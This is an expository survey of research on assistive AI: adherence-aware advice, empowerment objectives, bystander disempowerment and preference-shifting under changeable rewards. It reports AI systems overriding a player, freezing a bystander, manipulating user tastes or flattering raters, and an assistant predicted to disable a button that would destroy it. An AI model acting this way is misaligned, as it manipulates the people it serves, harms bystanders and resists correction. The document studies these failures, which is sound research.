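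In some tasks, adherence makes no difference to the advice. If a decision has no effect on the situations that follow, as when a doctor sees a series of unrelated patients, recommending the best action is optimal at any adherence level. The case for user-optimal advice depends on tasks where early steps commit people to later ones. Even then, the optimal recommendation changes only at certain adherence thresholds, like 0.5 in the two-step example, so a rough estimate of adherence is often enough.

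### One intervention or many

Sometimes an assistant can step in only once. Everything that happens afterwards is then up to the person, which leads to a simple rule. Narayanan and colleagues derive it for an assistant that can replace one of the person's actions with its own. If it chooses action $a$ in state $s$ and she acts alone from then on, the expected total is $Q^{\pi_H}(s,a)$. If it leaves her alone, the expected total is $V^{\pi_H}(s)$. The gain from intervening is

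$$\Delta(s,a) = Q^{\pi_H}(s,a) - V^{\pi_H}(s),$$

so the assistant should choose the action with the highest value under the person's own continuation. Because $V^{\pi_H}(s)$ is an average of $Q^{\pi_H}(s,a)$ over the actions she might take, the best action never has a negative gain. The value of an action under perfect play, which a chess engine would use, does not appear in the formula at all.

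The rule determines which action to choose, but deciding when to intervene is harder. Suppose the driver picks her route at the fork by tossing a coin, and the app may overrule her once. At the fork, her expected total is −17.75, the average of −20.5 and −15, so putting her on the back streets gains 2.75. At the junction, making her turn left gains 10.5, the difference between −6 and −16.5. She reaches the junction half the time, so saving the intervention for it gains 5.25 on average, and the app should wait. In a real task, the assistant has to estimate what opportunities are still to come. Problems like this belong to *optimal stopping*, the branch of probability that deals with when to take an offer and when to hold out for a better one.

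If the app can intervene more than once, the rule can pick the wrong action. Suppose the app may overrule the driver at both the fork and the junction. The rule still values the avenue at −20.5, because $Q^{\pi_H}$ is calculated as if she will get no more help. The app therefore sends her along the back streets, which takes 15 minutes, when taking the avenue and intervening again at the junction would take 10. To value the avenue correctly, the app would have to use the combined policy of driver and app, but that policy depends on the interventions the app is still trying to choose.

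Narayanan and colleagues keep $Q^{\pi_H}$ as an approximation, reasoning that if interventions are rare, events unfold much as they would if the person acted alone. In their chess simulations, the engine's moves became the better choice once interventions were frequent enough. Dieckow and Murena's modified decision process avoids the problem by working out all the advice together, but this requires a task small enough to plan through, and chess is far too large.

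Frequent advice can also be annoying. In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) let the assistant stay silent and give it a penalty $c$ for each piece of advice. They prove that the assistant then gives advice only when advising now, and continuing with the best advice afterwards, would leave the person at least $c$ better off than staying silent from then on. A designer can raise $c$ to find out where advice matters most. The assistant doesn't prompt a driver who already turns well or one who would ignore the prompts.

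### Learning how a person responds

So far the assistant has known $\pi_H$ and $\alpha$ from the start, which is unrealistic for a new user. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, studied an assistant that advises someone whose reward it does not know and whose biases may make her reject good advice. Dieckow and Murena estimate the person's policy directly instead of working back to a reward that would explain it. Their assistant has a probability for each possible combination of fallback policy and acceptance rate, and it updates these with Bayes' rule after each step. If it suggested $\hat{a}$ and she did $a$, the likelihood of her action is

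$$\alpha\,\mathbf{1}\{a = \hat{a}\} + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_H(a \mid s),$$

where the symbol $\mathbf{1}$ stands for 1 if she did what the assistant suggested and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the assistant gives even odds to $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, and knows that she would pick left or right at random without a suggestion. It suggests right. She goes right with probability 0.6 if $\alpha = 0.2$ and 0.9 if $\alpha = 0.8$. If she does go right, the probability that $\alpha = 0.8$ rises from 50% to 60%, and if she goes left, it falls to 20%. Going right is weaker evidence because she might have done so anyway. If she would certainly have gone right without help, she goes right with probability 1 for either value of $\alpha$, and the assistant learns nothing about her compliance. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out the same difficulty in measuring adherence from past records.

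To choose its next suggestion, the assistant draws several possible users from its current beliefs and works out the best advice for each. It then picks one of these suggestions at random, with probability proportional to how often it came up. Dieckow and Murena tested this method in a *gridworld*, a board of squares on which a simulated user walks to a target. The user gets a reward of 1 for reaching the target and loses 0.01 for each step, but landmarks attract or repel the user.

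When the assistant knew the user, user-optimal advice earned more on average than task-optimal advice across 20 random sets of attractions, and its results varied less. The advantage was largest at low acceptance rates. In a test on a board with strongly repellent zones, the user-optimal assistant had to learn about the user. For acceptance rates up to 0.3, it did about as well as an assistant that knew everything and significantly better than the task-optimal assistant. When the user moved at random, which its model did not account for, it did about as well as the task-optimal assistant. In another test, users accepted less and less advice, and an assistant that could also say nothing saved its suggestions for the critical squares.

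Results were worst when the assistant greatly overestimated how often the user would accept its advice. In the two-step example, however, underestimating does more harm. Mistaking an acceptance rate of 0.8 for 0.3 loses the user 0.24, whereas mistaking 0.3 for 0.8 loses her 0.06. But the harm from underestimating is limited, because advice designed for someone who rarely listens leaves her no worse off than she would be alone, and listening more often than expected can only help her. The harm from overestimating has no such limit. If the penalty for the wrong turn at the second choice were 10 instead of 1, an assistant that sent someone with $\alpha = 0.5$ to the right would leave her with −0.625 on average instead of 0.5.

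Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that if a designer knows only that adherence lies within some range, planning for the lowest value in that range gives the best guaranteed outcome. The designer therefore needs only a reliable lower bound on adherence.

Chen and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that the person will follow every piece of advice. Their learning algorithm then lowers its estimate of how often she follows advice as she ignores some. This makes the assistant try promising advice and learn whether she follows it. They prove an upper limit on the number of rounds in which the method gives clearly inferior advice. The limit grows with the square of the task's length, compared with the cube for a general-purpose method. While the estimate is still too high, though, people get advice suited to someone more compliant, which may be acceptable in a video game but not for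 a nervous driver approaching a difficult junction.

The gridworld is a toy environment, as Dieckow and Murena acknowledge, and the assistant may need to compute new policies after every step. The scoring also implicitly assumes that only the target and the number of steps matter, so a user's wish to avoid a landmark can only hurt the score. If the driver takes a longer route because she really dislikes the turn, an assistant built like this would treat her preference as a mistake to plan around, so someone has to separate her values from her mistakes before using the method.

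### Proposals that people cannot check

These models mostly treat acceptance as a trait of the person, the same for every suggestion. But people also turn down good proposals because they can't tell whether they are good. A programmer may reject a sweeping rewrite of her code that would improve it, because checking it would take all day, and accept a small patch that she can read in a minute. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, call this property of a proposal *evaluability*. In their model, the probability that a person accepts is

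$$P(\text{accept}) = \sigma\big(\kappa\,[\Delta V - \rho\, g(d)]\big), \quad \text{where } \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $\Delta V$ is how much better the proposed state is for her than the current one, $d$ is the distance between the two, and $g(d)$ is the burden of checking a change of that size. $\rho$ measures how heavily the burden counts for her, and $\kappa$ measures how decisively she responds to the balance between improvement and burden. Without the burden, the model would be Boltzmann rationality with two options.

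In this example, $\kappa = 1$, $\rho = 0.5$, and a change of size $d$ brings a gain of $d$ and a burden of $d^2$. Bigger changes bring larger gains, but the effort of checking them grows faster.

| Distance $d$ | Gain minus weighted burden | Probability of acceptance | Expected gain | Information about $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 12.1 |
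| 4 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 4.5 |

The assistant should propose the change of size 1 if the goal is a yes, and the change of size 2 if the goal is the largest expected gain from a single proposal. The last column shows how much her answer is expected to reveal about $\rho$, which is highest at distance 3, where she will probably say no.

That column is the *Fisher information*, a standard measure of how sensitively an observation depends on an unknown quantity. With $p$ as the probability of acceptance, it is

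$$I = \kappa^2\, g(d)^2\, p(1-p).$$

The factor $g(d)^2$ is small for small changes, because people who find checking hard accept tiny edits at about the same rate as people who find it easy. The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when the answer is nearly certain, as with a huge change that almost everyone rejects. For example, this person and one whose $\rho$ is 0.4 accept 62% and 65% of proposals at distance 1, rates that are hard to tell apart. They accept 18% and 35% at distance 3, and 2% and 8% at distance 4.

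Zhu and colleagues prove that the peak always falls where rejection is more likely than acceptance, provided that the burden keeps growing and eventually exceeds the gain. At the distance where she is equally likely to say yes or no, $p(1-p)$ is at its maximum and momentarily flat, but $g(d)^2$ is still rising, so a slightly larger change reveals more. The proposal is informative on average, but the assistant learns more from the less likely answer. If the assistant gives even odds to $\rho = 0.4$ and $\rho = 0.5$ and proposes the change of size 3, a rejection raises the probability of 0.5 to 56%, while an acceptance raises the probability of 0.4 to 66%.

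An assistant that ignores whether a person can evaluate its suggestions will misread their rejections. It treats every rejection as evidence about what the person wants, so when a programmer turns down a rewrite she can't check, it may conclude that she doesn't want her code improved.

Zhu and colleagues built a planner that looks two proposals ahead, considering how each possible answer to the first would change its beliefs before it picks the second. They tested it on simulated users who followed the acceptance formula exactly. In one task, a user started in a corridor that led to four branches and wanted to reach the end of one of them, and the assistant had five proposals to get the user there. When proposals were hard to check, the planner succeeded in 51.5% of 200 runs. A planner with the same model of the user that considered only the next answer succeeded in 21.5%, because it kept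 proposing jumps to the far end of a branch and users rejected nearly all of them. When checking was easier, the two-step planner had no advantage.

In the same task, a third planner looked two proposals ahead but ignored, while planning, what it might learn from the first answer. It succeeded in 76.5% of runs, 25 percentage points more than the planner that took learning into account. Zhu and colleagues explain that users' real answers were already informative in this task, so there was little need to plan for learning. That would explain a tie between the two planners, but not such a large gap. The results support looking further ahead and modeling the effort of checking, but they count against the more elaborate planning that the researchers recommend.

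The researchers designed a second task to isolate the value of learning. The assistant could make two proposals and did not know which of two goals the user preferred. It could propose a goal immediately, or first propose a less valuable halfway point and use the user's response as a hint about which goal they preferred. The planner that anticipated learning always tried a halfway point first and succeeded in 81.5% of runs, compared with 55.5% for the planner that ignored learning. When the researchers made the wrong halfway point more attractive, so that a user's response revealed less, the planner that anticipated learning stopped trying halfway points first and did about as well as the others.

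## The case for widening a person's options without inferring a reward

An app that infers the driver's goal can get it wrong, and its help may then work against her. Some researchers therefore want the assistant to increase her influence over what happens next without inferring her goal, so that she can pursue whatever goal she has.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a robot that operates four doors. A person wants to go through door C, but the robot infers from her movements that she wants B, and opens only B. A robot that tries to widen her options opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because she is too big to fit through, and D because it leads to the same place as C. The robot therefore can't measure her options just by counting open doors.

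### Measuring influence in bits

Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment in 2005. They based it on *mutual information*, which is how much a person's action $A$ tells an observer about a later state $S$:

$$I(A; S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A).$$

Here $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the later state, and $H(S \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the action. Both are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

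Suppose a person has two buttons and presses each half the time. If each button opens a different door, an observer who hasn't seen her choice has one bit of uncertainty about which door will open. Seeing the choice removes all of it, so the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If both buttons open the same door, she still has two buttons, but her choice makes no difference. The observer has no uncertainty before or after seeing it, so the mutual information is 0 − 0 = 0. If faulty wiring makes each button open the other's door one time in ten, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

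Klyubin's definition takes the highest value that any way of choosing could produce, while *effective empowerment* takes the value that the person's actual choices produce. If the buttons work perfectly but she presses the left one nine times in ten, her effective empowerment is about 0.47 bits, although the maximum is still 1 bit.

If the nervous driver panics and goes straight even when she has decided to turn left, her decision has no influence. Coaching her until she can make the turn would raise her maximum influence from zero to one bit. The app wouldn't have to know whether she also dislikes the turn, because she could still go straight. But if she dislikes the turn so much that she never decides to make it, coaching adds nothing to her effective empowerment.

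### From gridworlds to a cooking game

Du and colleagues tested their method on a grid where heavy blocks surround a simulated person and an assistant can move the blocks. They compared it with an assistant that inferred the person's goal from her moves. Each row covers 100 trials with the person starting in the centre.

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
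| Goal inference, two candidates including the right one | 100% | 2.6 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50% | 2.3 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so neither made progress. The empowerment assistant didn't get stuck this way but was slower, and the researchers conclude that goal inference is better when the list of candidate goals is short and correct.

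They also ran a study in which 20 people tried to land a spacecraft in a video game, helped by a software copilot that couldn't see the landing site. Exact empowerment took too long to compute, so the copilot simulated ten random continuations and received a bonus based on how widely the final positions varied. People landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it. Both versions of the copilot received a reward for successful landings, so the study tested adding empowerment to a known goal.

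Random continuations become a poor guide as tasks grow. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced them with *contrastive learning*, which trains neural networks to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. Each pair consists of a moment in the task and a state that might have followed some steps later. One network sees the current state and both players' actions, and learns to give a high score to the future that really followed and low scores to futures taken from other moments. Another network learns the same task without seeing the person's action. Apart from a constant, the difference between their scores estimates

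$$\log \frac{P(s^{+} \mid s, a)}{P(s^{+} \mid s)},$$

where $s$ is the current state, $a$ is the person's action and $s^{+}$ is the later state. Suppose she presses the left button and the left door opens. That outcome had probability 1 given her action and 1/2 without knowing it, so the base-2 logarithm of the ratio is 1. If both buttons open the same door, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The average of this quantity is the mutual information. The assistant receives it as a reward at every step and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, so it also has reason to set up situations where the person's actions will matter later.

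With two blocks on the grid, the new method eventually did about as well as the one by Du and colleagues. With five, seven or ten blocks, it did much better, and the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The team then used the cooking game Overcooked, where the assistant passes ingredients and dishes to a simulated cook that imitates human players. The scores are average rewards.

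| Kitchen | Contrastive empowerment | Inferred reward | Older empowerment method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In tests that involved no real people, the new method beat the random assistant by 21% to 40%. The reward-inference method barely beat the random assistant in one kitchen and didn't beat it in the other two, so these results don't show how empowerment compares with reward inference that works.

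### Coding assistants that stop at a decision

A coding assistant often starts well and then writes the wrong function because it has guessed what the programmer wants. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train language models to write the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer has a choice to make.

The Empower method cuts an existing program at a random point and measures how predictable the following text is. A language model gives a probability for each *token*, a short piece of text, and the method multiplies these probabilities. It keeps the longest stretch whose combined probability stays above a threshold, and trains the assistant to write that stretch and then stop. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.40. The running product is 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.37, so with a threshold of 0.8 the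 assistant learns to stop after the third token.

This relates to empowerment because a person's next token can't carry more information about the future than there is uncertainty about the token itself. Typing predictable text therefore gives her little influence, and she loses little if the assistant does it for her. But hard-to-predict text doesn't always give her much influence. A variable's name may be hard to predict and make no difference to the program, yet the assistant will stop there too.

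In the main simulation, a larger language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. The researchers compared Empower with untrained assistants and with assistants trained to write a fixed or random number of tokens. Empower produced correct programs most often with all three assistant models tested. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its success rate was more than double that of the best alternative. The comparison did not include an assistant that tried to infer what the programmer wanted or one that asked questions.

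Eighteen people then worked on one of two Python problems, for 25 minutes alone and 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant was trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
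| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

By these figures, people accepted about 17 suggestions each with Empower and 21 with the other assistant, but they had far fewer bad suggestions to read with Empower. The results cover preferences and editing, not whether people solved more problems.

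The training needed no human ratings, but people's preferences influenced the design. The researchers chose a combined probability of about 6% as the study's threshold after participants in a pilot tended to prefer that setting. This was far more permissive than the threshold of about 80% in the simulations.

### Does the measure assume no values?

The measure counts every distinct outcome equally. Adding a third button raises the maximum from 1 bit to 1.58, whether it opens a trapdoor or a library. Designers also have to decide which outcomes count as distinct. Suppose two buttons open the same door but switch on lights of different colours. The person has 1 bit if the description of the state includes the lights and none if it leaves them out.

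Myers and colleagues prove a link between empowerment and reward, and their assumptions show what the measure takes for granted about values. If $J$ is the person's average reward and $\mathcal{E}$ is her effective empowerment added up over time, then over long enough horizons

$$J \ge \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}},$$

where $e \approx 2.718$ and $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. More empowerment therefore guarantees more reward, but only on average over people whose rewards are spread uniformly across all states. Among these imaginary drivers, as many want to end up in a ditch as at the clinic. The proof also assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational and that every state is reachable.

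Some people want fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which leaves them with fewer choices of holiday, and say that an assistant should not hinder them. Du and colleagues saw a simple version of this conflict in the spacecraft study. When they gave the empowerment bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because landing would have limited where the craft could go.

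Jacob Cannell argues in the essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) that, over a long enough period, almost any goal calls for the same means, such as health, knowledge and wealth. An AI can therefore provide those without a detailed model of anyone's values. A longer planning horizon does sometimes help. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021), Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques trained an assistant to maximise the number of states another agent could reach. In a test that Cannell describes, that agent's reward lay at the end of a narrow tunnel. An assistant with a short horizon blocked the entrance because the agent could reach few states from inside the tunnel, but one with a longer horizon moved out of the way.

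Charlie Steiner objected in a comment on the essay that an AI with a longer horizon would have people accumulate resources and never spend them. Cannell accepts that long-term planning favours saving, and suggests either matching the AI's patience to the person's or using learned human values for short-term matters. Either remedy requires the AI to learn something about what people want, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

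Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, change the measure itself. For each possible goal $g$, they estimate the probability $C_g$ that the person would achieve it if she wanted it, reduced for delay and allowing for her mistakes. With their preferred settings, her power is

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{2}.$$

Squaring favours reliable options, so one certain outcome counts for more than two that each succeed half the time. Squaring also limits how many options the assistant should offer. If one item on a menu is worth 1 to a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 2$ and the rest are worth nothing, she picks that item 88% of the time from a menu of two, 60% from a menu of six and 28% from a menu of twenty. Her power is 0.63, 1.09 and 0.65 bits respectively, so twenty options are hardly better than two. Under Klyubin's measure, which doesn't account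 for mistakes, the menu of twenty would score 4.3 bits. In general, the best number of options is about $e^{\beta} - 1$, which is 6.4 here.

This deals with people who find too many options confusing, but not with the couple who want a child, because every goal still has equal weight. Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting goals by what the assistant learns about the person, which would make it a mixture of an empowering agent and the assistant in an assistance game. They also predict that without this weighting, the assistant would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because people would then lose its help permanently.

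### When helping one person disempowers another

All these assistants serve one person, although other people may share the space. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, study what happens to a *bystander*, someone the assistant affects but does not serve. (Chatbots may also disempower their own users, a risk that *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines in real conversations.) They define bystander disempowerment as

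$$D_B = J_B(\text{reference assistant}) - J_B(\text{trained assistant}),$$

where $J_B$ is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over the episode with later steps counting for less. The reference assistant acts at random. If $D_B$ is positive, the trained assistant has left the bystander with less influence than a random one would.

Yang and colleagues generated 5 by 5 grids with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walk to a goal, which then reappears somewhere else. The researchers varied the assistant's abilities, using 100 layouts for each set, and trained it either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer her goal and help her reach it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence.

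| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made no significant difference when the assistant had to stand beside a box to move it. With the stronger abilities, goal inference was much worse for the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze her to stop it. The empowerment calculation already modeled her movements as random, so that assistant had less reason to stop her. Stronger abilities did not always increase harm, possibly because an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user without getting in anyone's way.

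Some of the harm came from the assistant doing nothing. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant never let her out because freeing her wouldn't have helped the user. In another, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode.

The percentages come from small, crowded, artificial grids with boxes placed around the user's starting point, so they are not estimates for homes or offices. Comparisons between rows also need care, because the random assistant gains the same abilities as the trained one. In the last row, the random assistant presumably freezes the bystander sometimes, which makes that assistant easier to beat.

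An obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this in 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward.

A plain sum also ignores how unequally the two people share the influence. Heitzig and Potham propose combining individual powers $I_h$ as

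$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to whoever has least. With $\xi = 1$, two people with 2 bits each score 1.0, and a pair with 3 bits and 1 bit scores 0.68, although both pairs have 4 bits in total. Designers would have to choose $\xi$ themselves, and Heitzig and Potham leave experiments to a later paper.

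## The case that values are not a fixed function

An app that infers the driver's goal assumes that she has a stable reward, which is doubtful for two separate reasons. Her values may change over time, partly because of the app, so one reward wouldn't keep describing them. Some of the things she values may also have no common scale, in which case a single reward can't capture even her current values.

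### Rewards that the assistant can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study the first problem. Two members of the team, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, also helped to develop assistance games. Reinforcement learning's standard model, the *Markov decision process* (MDP), has one reward function. The team's *Dynamic Reward MDP* has a family of reward functions $R_\theta$ instead, one for each state of mind $\theta$ that the person might be in. Her state of mind can change along with the rest of the world:

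$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

This is the probability that the assistant's action $a_t$ leads to the situation $s_{t+1}$ and the state of mind $\theta_{t+1}$. Here $\theta$ can change, including in response to the assistant's actions, whereas in an assistance game it is hidden but fixed.

Suppose someone spends her free time each week as an assistant suggests. At first, a week of reading is worth 5 to her and a week of short video clips is worth 3. After one week of clips, her tastes change, and clips are worth 8 and reading 1.

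| Plan | By the values she holds each week | By her initial values | By her final values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks of reading | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Two weeks of clips | 3 + 8 = 11 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 8 + 8 = 16 |

Mixing the two activities is never the best option. The assistant should recommend reading if her initial values are the standard, and clips if either of the other columns is. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

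### Why a static assumption can reward influence

A designer who assumes fixed preferences writes a reward with no $\theta$ in it, and so never decides which of the person's values should count. The training method then determines this by default. A recommender system trained on clicks records each click when it happens, so every click reflects the person's tastes at that moment, and the system maximises the first column of scores. It needs no concept of a preference to do this. It learns from its data that people click more in the weeks after watching clips, just as it might learn that they click more at weekends, and plans accordingly.

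The further ahead the system plans, the better changing her tastes compares with leaving them alone. Over one week, the clips bring a total reward of 3, compared with 5 without them. Over two weeks the totals are 11 and 10, and over ten weeks they are 75 and 50. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two sets of values and a one-way switch between them. If the long-run average reward after the switch (8 in this example) exceeds the best average available without it (5), a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the switch.

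Planning only a short way ahead can make some kinds of influence worse, even though it seems an obvious remedy for others. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. A system that plans only one step ahead keeps choosing it, while one that plans further ahead learns to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons.

Chatbots trained with RLHF are closer to the last column. Raters judge a response after reading it, so training rewards whatever leaves them approving, including flattery.

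### Eight ways to choose whose values count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what an aligned assistant should maximise. The table applies them to the two-week example, for one person who starts as a reader and another who starts with the clip-watcher's tastes. This assumes that each would keep doing her favourite activity without an assistant, and that a week of reading would give the clip-watcher a reader's tastes.

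| Notion | Values that score the plan | Advice to the reader | Advice to the clip-watcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she holds each week | Clips | Clips |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Clips | Clips |
| Initial reward | Those she starts with | Reading | Clips |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have held without the assistant | Reading | Clips |
| Constrained real-time | Those she holds each week, provided the assistant doesn't alter how they develop | Reading | Clips |
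| Myopic | Those she holds now, looking one week ahead | Reading | Clips |
| Privileged | One set that the designers choose | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | All of them: none may rate the plan below doing nothing | Reading | Clips |

Real-time reward scores each step by the person's values at that step, and final reward scores every step by the values they end up with. Both are too permissive, since maximizing either would turn the reader into a clip-watcher. In a starker example, Bob rates being left alone at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Once the theories have converted him, he rates them at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over three steps, converting him earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 in real-time reward, and leaving him alone earns 30. Under final reward, converting him scores higher even if there is only one step, because that step is scored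 by his new ratings.

Five of the notions give the reader sensible advice, but because they protect whatever values a person had when the assistant arrived, they also leave the clip-watcher watching clips, even if she would be glad to get back to books. Three of the five (initial reward, natural shifts and myopic reward) don't even rule out harmful influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. Judged by his present ambition, the best plan is to push him into poetry and keep him there, although he will then rate every step at −10. All three notions recommend this plan.

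The constrained notion does prevent influence, but in most of the researchers' examples the only policy it then permits is to do nothing. ParetoUD, their own proposal, allows influence if every set of values agrees that the plan is at least as good as doing nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t R_\theta\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{nothing}}\left[\sum_t R_\theta\right] \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

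Among the plans that pass, it picks one that no other passing plan can improve on by some values without doing worse by others. For the clip-watcher, replacing a week of clips with reading gains 2 by a reader's values and loses 7 by her own, so the test rules it out. ParetoUD departs from the default in only one of the paper's five worked examples, and the result is odd. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. The assistant makes him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three.

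That leaves privileged reward, where designers pick the values that count. This works if they pick well, but the rewards alone don't determine which values to pick. Diana is tired and doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her into exercise. After it does, she is full of energy and glad of the nudges. Carroll and colleagues give her exactly the same rewards as Bob. Someone who sides with the energetic Diana and the unconverted Bob must be relying on something other than the rewards, so no formula that uses only those rewards can give both of them the right advice. Better measurement would not remove the difficulty, because Carroll and colleagues already assume complete knowledge of how each person's values would change.

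### Successors to the dynamic-reward model

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice, and that AI systems inevitably influence the people who use them. They want to govern this influence instead of avoiding it. In their framework, a person has four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The assistant maximises its estimate of her well-being within certain limits. These include caps on how much the layers conflict over time and on how dissatisfied she is with the whole course of events when she looks back from the end.

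Kanwal and Tran's framework is a sketch without experiments, and these two limits don't protect the reader. If she thinks of herself as a reader but craves clips, her layers conflict, which counts against the clips. But the conflict disappears if she stops thinking of herself as a reader. She would then endorse the outcome too, since they measure endorsement by the preferences she ends up with. They also call for limits on manipulation and on how far an assistant may shift someone's preferences. Those limits could protect her, but designers would have to decide how much shifting is too much.

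An assistant can also hold back a change that a person needs to make. Researchers at Google DeepMind modelled this in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026). Let $V$ be a user's values, $M$ the assistant's picture of them, and $E$ the values that would suit current circumstances. Their rates of change are

$$\dot V = \eta\,(M - V) + k\,(E - V), \qquad \dot M = \lambda\,(V - M).$$

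The assistant pulls the user towards its picture of her with strength $\eta$, she learns from circumstances at rate $k$, and the assistant updates its picture at rate $\lambda$. If circumstances drift at a steady speed $v$, her values end up trailing them by

$$\frac{\eta + \lambda}{\lambda k}\, v.$$

With the researchers' default settings ($\eta = \lambda = 0.1$ and $k = 0.05$), she is 40 time steps behind. Without the assistant's pull she would be 20 behind, and with a pull of 0.5 she would be 120 behind. At the default pull, updating faster by raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 reduces the lag to 24 steps.

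She may not notice the problem, because the assistant's estimate of her values lags behind them by $v/\lambda$ however hard the assistant pulls. A stronger pull therefore doesn't make the assistant seem more out of date to her. These results come from formulas and simulations, with no data from people. The model also assumes that people do better the closer their values are to what circumstances reward, which is a poor assumption about someone resisting an unjust norm. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that such resistance can be morally necessary.

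Following every change would be a mistake too, because some are only noise. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, more than 400 participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. When they saw a case again, they changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the case. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to vary at random. An assistant should follow a considered change of mind and ignore a lapse of attention, but it often can't tell which occurred from the choices alone.

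### Choices without a common scale

The kidney answers were less stable when each patient had several advantages over the other. Participants might waver over such cases because they are tired, or because they think that neither patient has the stronger claim and that the claims aren't equal either. Philosophers call such claims *incommensurable*.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) discusses an example from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student has to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother, and finds neither option better. The *small-improvement test* checks whether he regards them as equal. If he did, any improvement to one of them would make him prefer it. But he would still be torn if he learned that he could contribute slightly more to the fight than he had thought, so he does not regard them as equal. A reward function cannot represent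 this, because it gives each option a number, and of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Decision theorists call the assumption that any two options compare in one of these ways *completeness*.

The test can't rule out ignorance, which would produce the same result. Someone who doesn't know which of two options is better won't be swayed by a slight improvement to one of them either. A minority of philosophers think all hard choices come from this kind of ignorance. If they are right, the student has a hidden ranking, and an assistant could try to infer it. But Wang thinks the student would remain torn even after learning exactly what each choice would bring.

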